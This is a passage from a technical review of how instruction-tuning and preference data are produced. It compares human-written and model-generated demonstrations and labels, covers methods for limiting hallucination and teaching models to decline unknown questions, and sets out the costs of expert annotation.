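Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well than penalizing changes to the student's outputs. Both successful methods also helped on Alpaca. After five passes, accuracy on known facts was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, compared with 79.5% with ordinary tuning. Self-distillation did not noticeably reduce the quality of the student's answers, while attention-only training may have lowered it by a few points. Attention-only training may also be less dependable in larger models, where the researchers report having to restrict updates to a single part of the attention layers.

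These methods prevent forgetting, but they do not teach the student to recognise what it does not know. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects the student's own answers, does not necessarily teach this either. If the student begins a sentence about an unfamiliar painter's birthplace, a teacher that knows the answer will push it toward the right city and assign little probability to an admission of ignorance.

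### Choosing answers and teachers that suit the student

Developers can also collect several teachers' answers to each prompt and keep the one that best fits the student. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) selects the answer to which the student assigns the highest probability before training on any of them. This raised average benchmark scores by up to 13.8 points compared with using only the strongest teacher's answers. When the answers came from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 data, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way beat the official Tülu 3 instruction-tuned model by 3.5 points, with a third of the data and half as many passes over it.

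The method should exclude some unfamiliar claims, since a student gives a low probability to a name or date it has never seen. But the student can also give a high probability to an answer because its wording is familiar, or because it repeats a misconception the student already has. Average benchmark scores don't show whether the student makes fewer things up, so the method's effect on factual reliability is still uncertain.

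Using a teacher from the student's own model family is an easier way to match the answers to what the student knows. Models in the same family often share pretraining data, which may be why same-family teachers seemed to help in Feuer and Hegde's comparison. But a much larger teacher from the same family will still have learned many things that the student has not.

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, instead try to remove the teacher's pretrained knowledge from its answers. They compare the tuned teacher with its own base model and choose each token $v$ to maximise

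$$\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

considering only tokens that the tuned model finds reasonably likely. This favours what the teacher learned after pretraining, such as how to respond to a request, over what both versions know.

They generated answers to 250,333 real requests with three teachers and trained three students on each set. All nine students scored 1.4 to 6.0 points higher on WildBench than students trained on the same teachers' ordinary answers. However, model judges scored the answers for general quality, and nobody checked their factual accuracy. Lowering the score of any token to which the base model assigns a high probability could also remove correct facts and leave less likely, false ones, so the method needs a test of factual accuracy before developers rely on it to close the gap.

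### Teaching the student to decline

Developers can change the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know" instead of removing the questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a 2024 experiment that suggests why this should work. When a tuned model met an unfamiliar question, it imitated the answers attached to the unfamiliar questions in its training data. A student trained on admissions of ignorance instead of confident statements should therefore admit ignorance when it meets other unfamiliar questions.

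Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to the student. These are the results on new questions at the best point in training, as percentages of all questions:

| Answers to unknown questions in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The student's wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points and its right answers by 7, which is worthwhile for most uses. Longer training did not undo this. After 50 passes, the share of its given answers that were right was still 62%.

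Lewis and colleagues added 100 examples with "I don't know" responses to their television-manual data. Reviewers found hallucinations in 6 of 100 answers, down from 7, and the number of fully acceptable answers rose from 82 to 91. The student never declined a question it should have answered.

Students should decline different questions, because what each one knows depends on its own pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues' students did learn to avoid toxic text as ChatGPT does, but a model can recognise an offensive request from its wording, whatever facts it knows. A teacher's admissions of ignorance reflect what the teacher doesn't know, so a public dataset can't contain the right ones for every student. Developers have to test each student on the questions before training it. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question, or over 15 million for their dataset.

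Reinforcement learning can adapt to the student automatically, because it scores answers that the student actually gives. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If $c$ is 1, the student should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if $c$ is 4, when it is more than 80% sure. If $c$ is 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so any guess is better than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that training after pretraining often works this way, since it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

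In the example of the painters, any penalty above one-ninth of a point would make the student decline instead of guessing with a 10% chance of success. But Goldberg notes that if a student never says "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no such answer to reward. Schulman therefore proposed using demonstrations to teach the student how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

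## Human-written instructions and answers compared with generated ones

Requests that people typed into a chatbot usually train a somewhat better student model than generated requests do when the same teacher model answers both. But generated answers often train a better student than human-written ones, at least on problems with a definite solution. Early studies changed the requests, the answers and the teacher at once, so they could not separate these effects.

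### Twelve datasets and one base model

In 2023, Wang and colleagues made the broadest early comparison by training LLaMA 13B on each of twelve datasets and on two mixtures. Their human mixture combines FLAN V2, Open Assistant 1, a set of worked reasoning examples and Dolly, written by employees of the software company Databricks. The other mixture adds to this human data three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models: ShareGPT, Code-Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's requests with GPT-4's answers.

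The last column of the table averages six tests: MMLU, TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages), the win rate against Davinci-003, and tests of maths, reasoning and coding.

| Training data | Tokens per answer | MMLU | TyDi QA | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3 | 43.2 | | |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 30.4 | 41.3 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 31.1 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
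| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 213 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Human mixture | | 50.2 | 47.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Human and GPT mixture | | 49.3 | 45.6 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

After training on Self-Instruct, the student scored almost 12 points lower on MMLU than it did without that training. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its teacher, an untuned GPT-3. Alpaca started from the same seed tasks but used a better teacher, and its student gained almost 3 points.

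The human mixture gave a higher MMLU score than any dataset with generated answers, but adding the GPT data raised the average from 39.2 to 45.2. Most of that 6-point gain comes from two of the six tests, the win rate (3.6 points) and coding (1.8 points). One of the added datasets consists entirely of coding tasks. On the other four tests, the two mixtures score nearly the same, averaging 43.8 and 44.7.

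The human mixture is also a poor sample of human writing in general. About 80% of its examples come from older language-processing datasets to which people added instructions or reasoning. Only Dolly and Open Assistant contain requests and answers that people wrote from scratch for instruction tuning.

### Why these scores can't be traced to human or machine authorship

The datasets differ in teacher, answer length and task mix, and all three affect the scores. Length seems to matter most for the win rate. The three datasets that average over 100 tokens per answer gave win rates of 58% to 71%, and the other nine gave 3% to 22%. Volunteers wrote one of those three, Open Assistant. Across the students, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer, which tends to rise with length. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 scored answers only by token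 count, but they conclude that such scores may not reflect ability alone.

Comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca comes closest to a controlled test, because both were trained on the same requests. Using GPT-4, the better teacher, to write the answers raised the win rate by 41 points but MMLU by only 2. But the new answers were also two and a half times as long, and the judge, GPT-4, was scoring a model trained on its own answers.

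The same change lowered the TyDi QA score from 31.1 to 23.5, far below the untrained model's 43.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student lost some of its ability in other languages because the training data was almost entirely English. Answer style may also have contributed. The test supplies a passage containing the answer and scores the overlap between the student's words and a short reference, so a student that writes full sentences loses points even when its answer is correct. Training on Open Assistant's human-written answers, which are also long, lowered the score by 10 points.

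Students trained on generated answers were sometimes more truthful than those trained on human ones. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. The model scored 23.6% before instruction tuning, 22.4% after training on Self-Instruct, 32.1% after the human mixture and 60.0% after ShareGPT. OpenAI had probably trained ChatGPT to avoid many well-known misconceptions, and a student could copy that caution from ChatGPT's answers in ShareGPT. These scores are little evidence of accuracy on obscure facts, where the knowledge gap is more of a problem.

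Wang and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students rate answers to 332 requests. They generally preferred models whose training included GPT data. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined mixture had a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture (43.4%). But the human raters, judging each answer separately, appeared to find the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

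### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a small set of carefully chosen human examples could be enough. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They used only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long or written in the first person. They trained LLaMA 65B for 15 passes over the 1,000 examples.

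Crowd workers compared the resulting model with others on 300 new requests. They generally preferred it to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They also rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and Davinci-003's 65%.

The result is good evidence that a developer doesn't need much data to teach a strong base model how to answer. It is weaker evidence that human-written data is better than generated data, because the datasets also differ in length. LIMA's answers average about 685 tokens, roughly ten times as long as Alpaca's. Most of the test requests also came from the researchers and their friends. Separate groups wrote the training and test requests, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had been in close contact, so the two sets may resemble each other.

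A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that selection matters, whoever wrote the data. Zhou and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. People wrote both sets, but ChatGPT rated the answers from the model trained on filtered examples half a point higher on a six-point scale.

### Changing only the requests

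The cleanest way to compare human-written requests with generated ones is to have the same teacher model answer both. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took the opening messages of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, and gave the remaining 453,889 requests to Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B. For comparison, they used datasets in which the same two models had also written the requests, using the empty-user-turn method of Xu and colleagues.

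They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples and had GPT-4 score its answers on MT-Bench from 1 to 10:

| Teacher for the answers | Examples | Human requests | Generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Human requests gave an advantage of 0.6 to 0.7 points, several times the variation between repeated runs of the test. This is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found with WildChat, whose answers came from older models.

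Selection may explain part of the advantage. To match the size of the smaller dataset, Ma and colleagues had a model score their examples and kept the best 49,052, about a ninth of the total. The group that built MT-Bench also released LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the test may suit models trained on that log. With the full datasets, three of four base models did better when trained on human requests, but OLMo 2 13B scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with generated ones. Only the generated set in that comparison contained follow-up turns, which probably matters, because OLMo did better with human requests on the first turn of each conversation and worse on the second.

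For reasoning problems, it seems to matter less whether a person or a model wrote the question. Guha and colleagues collected questions from 21 sources for maths, 27 for code and 14 for science, and had DeepSeek R1 answer all of them. They then trained the same base model on an equal number of examples from each source. In maths, the best generated source scored 58.8 and the best human source 58.5. In science, questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks did slightly better than physics questions from Stack Exchange, 45.3 to 43.2. In code, the top two sources were a programming forum and a collection of competition problems, both human. Across all the tests, the best and worst sources of code questions differed by 17 points, so choosing a good source matters far more than choosing between human and generated questions.

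Requests matter even less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers. In *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three specialist teachers write 1,000 questions on maths, code and instruction following, with no examples to imitate. The student trained on these questions scored 31.31 overall, compared with 31.18 for a student trained on 7,458 real requests. In maths alone, training on 8 real questions worked about as well as training on 17,000. The researchers attribute this to the student being able to answer one question thousands of times and make different mistakes, each of which gives the teacher something to correct. These tests have answers that a program can check, so they would not detect worse performance in advice or creative writing, where real users' requests seem to help most.

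### Changing only the answers

Ma and colleagues also kept the requests the same and changed the answers. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes the answers its users received from 25 models in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 on MT-Bench when trained on the best of these answers for each request, and 6.82 when trained on new answers from Llama 3.1 405B. Better answers therefore raised the score about four times as much as human requests did.

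Models wrote both sets of answers in that comparison. The clearest results on human answers come from maths. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of a Mistral model trained on the same questions with answers from different sources. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model scored 44.3% with the dataset's original solutions, 58.1% with Claude's and 61.7% with GPT-4's. On a set of short programming tasks, it scored 37.0% with GPT-4's answers and 30.3% with the original ones.

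Models usually explain more steps than human solvers do, which could account for the gain. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) tests this by having a model expand human solutions to algebra problems into detailed steps. Models trained on the expanded solutions scored below 24%, while those trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote from the question alone scored 30.2%, so extra detail doesn't fully explain the gain. The paper proposes that models learn more easily from another model's wording because it is more familiar to them. This fits Zhang, Dai and Peng's finding that models do better when trained on answers to which they already assign a high probability.

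The advantage of generated answers disappears on some tasks where the answer is only a label. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Mistral scored 77.2% after training on the correct labels alone, but 66.2% after training on GPT-4's answers and 55.5% after training on Claude's. Such a task involves little reasoning that an answer could spell out, and training on a teacher model's reasoning towards a wrong choice hurts performance.

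None of these tests measures how often a student model invents facts. That risk depends more on how far the writer's knowledge exceeds the student's than on whether the writer is a person or a model.

### How much a few human examples add

Developers can combine human and generated examples. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) kept the training set's size fixed and gradually replaced human examples with generated ones. They used four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about one. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new examples from the original source texts, and they trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting mixtures.

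On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it considerably. Including as few as 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved performance over generated data alone. The decline from replacing the last human examples also appeared when the researchers trained on some of the claim-checking datasets and tested on another. This suggests that the decline wasn't only due to quirks shared by the human training data and the human-written test questions.

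Ashok and May then estimated how many generated examples would match 200 human ones. They fitted the student's score $y$ to the number of generated examples $x$:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Adding 200 human examples to $x$ generated ones raises the score by some amount $\Delta$. Solving for the number of extra generated examples that would give the same gain yields

$$x_{\text{extra}} = x\left(e^{\Delta / a_1} - 1\right)$$

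The median estimate was 237 for FEVER, a claim-checking dataset; 16,905 for WANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another; and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA, which has questions about children's stories. These figures vary with $x$, because the formula makes the number of extra examples needed for a given gain proportional to it. Human examples therefore look more valuable to a developer who already has plenty of generated data.

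A few human examples could be teaching the student model the style of human answers. The generated questions and answers were longer than the human ones, and the question-answering tests score answers by their overlap with human answers. Learning this style cannot explain the gains in claim checking, where the answer is a label. Some of the data counted as human was also partly generated, since GPT-3 drafted the examples in WANLI before people revised and labelled them.

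### What a teacher may not know

Requests from real users reflect needs that a teacher model would not predict, such as the Warsaw students' many questions about class schedules. People also know local conventions that models get wrong. Pęzik and colleagues explain that in formal Polish email, the line after a greeting ending in a comma starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature. English does the opposite in both. An email in the style of GPT-4 broke these rules and opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Polish writer would naturally use.

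The project's early models switched between Polish and English conventions. Fewer than 100 good human-written emails were enough to correct this. Later training on preference data brought back some of the English habits, because models trained mostly on English had written many of the preferred answers. Pęzik and colleagues report these as observations, without a controlled comparison of human and generated emails.

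Human instructions were much less effective at teaching facts about Poland. On 600 questions about Polish language and culture, Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.7% after training on the project's mostly human instructions, while Meta's own tuned version scored 47.8%. The score rose to 65.2% when the developers continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens of text, much of it Polish, before training on the same instructions. This fits the evidence that instruction tuning is a poor way to add knowledge.

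Ma and colleagues found something similar in Japanese. They translated their human-written requests with DeepL and had the same two teachers answer in Japanese. The students learned to follow Japanese instructions, but they lagged on topics such as Japanese history and manners unless the base model had further pretraining in the language. Llama 3.1 405B produced the better students in English, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B produced the better ones in Japanese, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so a developer has to test a teacher in the language the student will use. The translated requests also still reflect the needs of the original users, so they do not show what people in Japan would have asked.

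### Where human data falls short

Ashok and May found that human writers took shortcuts and were far more likely than GPT-3.5 to ask questions whose answers were at the start of the text. About 20% of the human-written claims in FEVER were also duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the generated ones. Student models trained on the human examples still performed better, so variety is not a sufficient measure of quality.

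Working conditions can encourage human writers to rush. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya who took work from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. Her first project stopped two days after she started and was then cancelled. When another offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. One account can't show how common this is, but tired workers who fear losing a project have little reason to be careful.

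Human-written data can also come from a small group of writers. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, and researchers on the LIMA project wrote a fifth of its examples. Older public datasets also contain errors. Pęzik and colleagues adapted several of them early in the Polish project and found many simplistic or wrong examples, which annotators then had to correct.

Some text that people are paid to write now comes from language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. The study covered one task on one platform, and summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. A developer who buys such text pays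 for human writing but gets a model's style and errors, without knowing which model produced them. Such text also makes human and generated data look more alike in comparisons than they are. Katya had to install monitoring software before starting work, but workers can still copy a chatbot's answer from another device.

### What expert writing costs

Advertised pay varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the job board AITraining.jobs' summary of its own listings, gives a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026, with typical rates between $35 and $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same board, shows rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Workers may earn less than these advertised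 rates.

The work is also slow. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

Mercor's finances give some idea of the size of this market. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to contractors. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026).

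Demand for human expertise has therefore grown even as models have taken over most demonstration writing. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that better models need more specialised knowledge, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Much of the spending goes on having experts write grading criteria and evaluate models, rather than write demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can use the criteria to score a student model's own answers. The business is fragile because it relies on a few large customers. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a security breach. It is now looking for clients among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

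These prices allow a rough comparison at equal cost. Suppose an expert earns $50 an hour and spends two hours on one example. If the supplier passes on two-thirds of what it charges to the expert, the developer pays $150. For the same money, the 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher used by Xu and colleagues would write about 136,000 examples.

On WANLI, one human example was worth about 85 generated ones, so human writing is the better buy there if it costs less than 85 times as much. At Self-Instruct's cost of 0.7 cents per example, the limit is about 60 cents, which buys 43 seconds of work at $50 an hour. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the limit is about 9 cents, or 7 seconds of work. Cheaper generation has therefore removed most of the reason to pay people to write ordinary examples in bulk. There is more reason to pay them when the teacher model cannot produce the example, as with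 a specialist's unpublished methods or a language the model writes badly. Companies with the strongest models are often in this position, because they have no better model to learn from.

### Terms that restrict the use of generated answers

Generated answers can come with legal restrictions. OpenAI, for example, bans using its models' output to train competing models, which kept the Stanford group from selling Alpaca. Ma and colleagues discarded the original answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M partly because some came from commercial models with similar restrictions. They replaced them with answers from models whose weights are public, so that others could use the dataset commercially.

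Models with open weights can still come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on its outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Pęzik and colleagues worry that teams that rely on other companies' models may never learn to build instruction data themselves, and would then depend on whatever terms those companies set.

Hiring people avoids these restrictions only if they write the text themselves. If a contractor pastes in an answer from a commercial chatbot, the developer may unknowingly train a competing model on restricted text.

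## Human and model preference labels at equal cost

Given the same number of labels, a strong model's preferences train a student model about as well as people's do, or slightly worse. Model labels are clearly better on small budgets because the same money buys about 67 to 127 times as many labeled pairs, depending on the task. Their benefit levels off early, though, and human data sometimes catches up once a developer spends more than ten times as much. Nearly all of this evidence measures which answers raters like, and both people and model judges often miss false statements.

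### Equal numbers of labels

The early comparisons gave each side the same number of labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 L, then a large Google model, relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled. For most tasks, the model wrote out its reasons before assigning probabilities to the tokens "1" and "2". The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's, and used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. People then rated the trained models' answers.

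| Task | Measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the student trained on PaLM's labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. This is a little surprising, because the reward model trained on PaLM's labels predicted human choices less accurately, at 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue.

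PaLM agreed with the human labels on summaries 78% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between people in earlier research. The comparison favours PaLM because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Agreement was much lower with smaller models, falling to 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2. In 56% of pairs, that model also picked the same position after the answers were swapped. Even so, people preferred a model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time.

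Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, got a less favourable result for model labels. They tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 Alpaca examples, had it write two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions, and collected labels from 16 crowdworkers and from GPT-4. After reinforcement learning, crowdworkers compared each student with Davinci-003:

| Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (instruction tuning only) | 44% |
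| GPT-4 | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

GPT-4's labels therefore gave about half the improvement, although GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers almost as often as they agreed with each other (65% and 66%). The 5-point gap is only about two standard errors on a test of 805 requests. The evaluation may also have favoured the human labels, because raters from the same small pool labelled the training data and judged the students. A student that learned these raters' tastes, including their liking for long answers, would get higher ratings from them.

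Human preference labels cost far more than the same number of model labels. Lee and colleagues put the price of a label at $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues paid $0.30 per human label and about $0.012 per label from their pool of model annotators. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore not buy the same number of each.

### Equal spending

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fixed the budget instead. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on helpful dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Each training run used $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 worth of data from one source. For human data they added a $13,000 budget, which buys 10,000 pairs, because the smaller budgets buy so few.

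The human dialogue data came from three existing collections, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and the Stanford Human Preferences set (SHP), and the human summary data came from OpenAI's existing TL;DR set. For the generated data, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote conversations and posts from persona descriptions, then two candidate answers to each. Qwen3 32B compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label.

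Every student went through instruction tuning on the preferred answers, followed by DPO. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student after instruction tuning. The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the student may move from that copy, and the researchers set it to 0.1. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero, so the loss is 0.69.

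The label only determines which answer is $y_w$. Suppose 75% of the labels for a certain kind of pair favour the shorter answer. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is 0.75 in favour of the shorter answer. If the labeller also makes random mistakes on one pair in ten, the 75% becomes 70%, and the student learns a weaker preference in the same direction. If the labeller consistently prefers long answers, the student learns the opposite preference, and more labels from that labeller reinforce it.

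### What the money buys

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the cost of human data by dividing the crowdworker costs of an earlier Anthropic project, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. This gave $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation, and they used $1.30.

For the generated data they counted tokens and multiplied by a commercial provider's prices. These are the totals for the two finished datasets:

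| | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging the pairs | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Pairs in the final dataset | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |

A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 769 human pairs, about 98,000 generated dialogue pairs or about 52,000 generated summary pairs.

Judging accounts for over 98% of the cost of the generated data, mostly because Qwen compared every pair 32 times and gave its reasons each time. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a dialogue pair matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. With one vote per pair, the dialogue data would have cost about $48 instead of $1,068. The extra votes may not even bring labels closer to human ones. When Lee and colleagues sampled PaLM's reasoning 16 times and averaged the results, agreement with people fell from 78.0%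 to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

### Early gains, then a plateau

A model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared each student's answers to 2,048 test requests with the preferred answers in the test sets. The test sets came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's human-labelled data. Banerjee and colleagues trained every student twice, with different samples of the data, and the curves from the two runs had the same shape.

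Most of the gain from generated dialogue data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 budget. Over the same range, the share of Olmo's answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, so the extra data made its answers worse in a way that isn't a matter of taste.

HelpSteer3 was the best of the human dialogue sets. Spending up to $1,000 on it barely changed the students' performance, and no human set beat generated data at any budget tested for both. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best result from generated data for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

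Human data did worse on summaries and stayed below the best generated result for all three models, even at $13,000. Small amounts harmed Qwen, which could already summarise before tuning. Its win rate fell from 0.41 to 0.20 after 230 human pairs, recovered to 0.42 after 6,000 and reached 0.53 after 12,000, which cost $15,600.

A simple calculation shows why cheap labels might win early and then stop helping. Suppose, as an invented example, that the labels have to settle 100 separate questions of taste, such as whether people who ask for a recipe prefer a list to a paragraph. Each label is one vote on one question. If a labeller's average opinion differs from users' by $b$, a label costs $c$ and the budget is $B$, the mean squared error in the estimated share of users is

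$$E = b^2 + \frac{100 \times 0.25 \times c}{B}$$

where 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when opinion is evenly divided. Give people no bias and a price of $1.30, and give the model a bias of 5 percentage points and a price of $0.0102. These are the typical errors, $\sqrt{E}$, in percentage points:

| Budget | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 28.5 | 5.6 |
| $1,000 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
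| $13,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

By $400, the error with model labels is almost all bias, and no budget can bring it below 5 points. The error with human labels keeps falling as spending increases. I chose the bias and the number of questions to make the two errors meet near $13,000, so the example illustrates the shape of the curves and is not a prediction.

### Mixing the two sources

A mixture should do well if human labels are less biased and generated ones less noisy. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures on a $13,000 budget, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. For summaries, the 95% split bought about 9,500 human pairs and 33,500 generated ones, and the 99% split bought about 9,900 human pairs and 6,700 generated ones.

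Llama scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with these mixtures, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for the best generated set. Averaged over its two runs, no mixture clearly beat the better single source on either task. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining human and PaLM labels for summaries.

Students trained on the summary mixtures wrote 37 tokens on average, while those trained on generated data wrote 92 and those trained on human data wrote 213. Training on a mixture of the two should produce an average between 92 and 213. The mixtures' poor scores may therefore reflect a problem with training on the combined set, so they don't show that human labels add nothing to generated ones. Ashok and May found large gains from a few human examples when the rest of the data was generated, though they studied demonstrations instead of preferences, on fact-checking and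 reading questions.

### Labels or answers?

In Banerjee and colleagues' budget comparison, the human and generated sets differ in their requests and answers as well as their labels, and the student trains on the preferred answers before it learns from any comparison between answers. Lee and colleagues kept the requests and answers fixed, as did Dubois and colleagues.

That first stage can improve a model more than training on preferences does. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning raised LLaMA's win rate with human raters from 6.5% to 44.3%, and reinforcement learning on human preferences then raised it to 55.1%. Instruction tuning therefore produced over three-quarters of the total gain. Llama and Olmo started with win rates near zero on summaries, so much of their improvement on the generated data could come from copying a tuned model's answers. Training on the same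 generated pairs with random labels would show how much of the improvement came from Qwen's judging, which cost $1,000.

The generated data also fits the tests unusually well. The researchers modeled its dialogue on a conversation from Anthropic's set and filtered it to match that set's lengths. The dialogue test requests came from the same collection. HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long. But the close match can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's human data did worse than HelpSteer3.

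For summaries, the labelling and judging criteria also overlap. Qwen chose the training labels by coverage, accuracy and coherence, and gave little weight to polished sentences. The test judge's prompt repeats these criteria, partly in the same words, and adds strict rules on conciseness and format. The people who labelled OpenAI's data years earlier followed different instructions. Some of the gap on summaries could therefore arise because only one group of models was trained on labels chosen by criteria that the judge also used.

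### What the win rate measures

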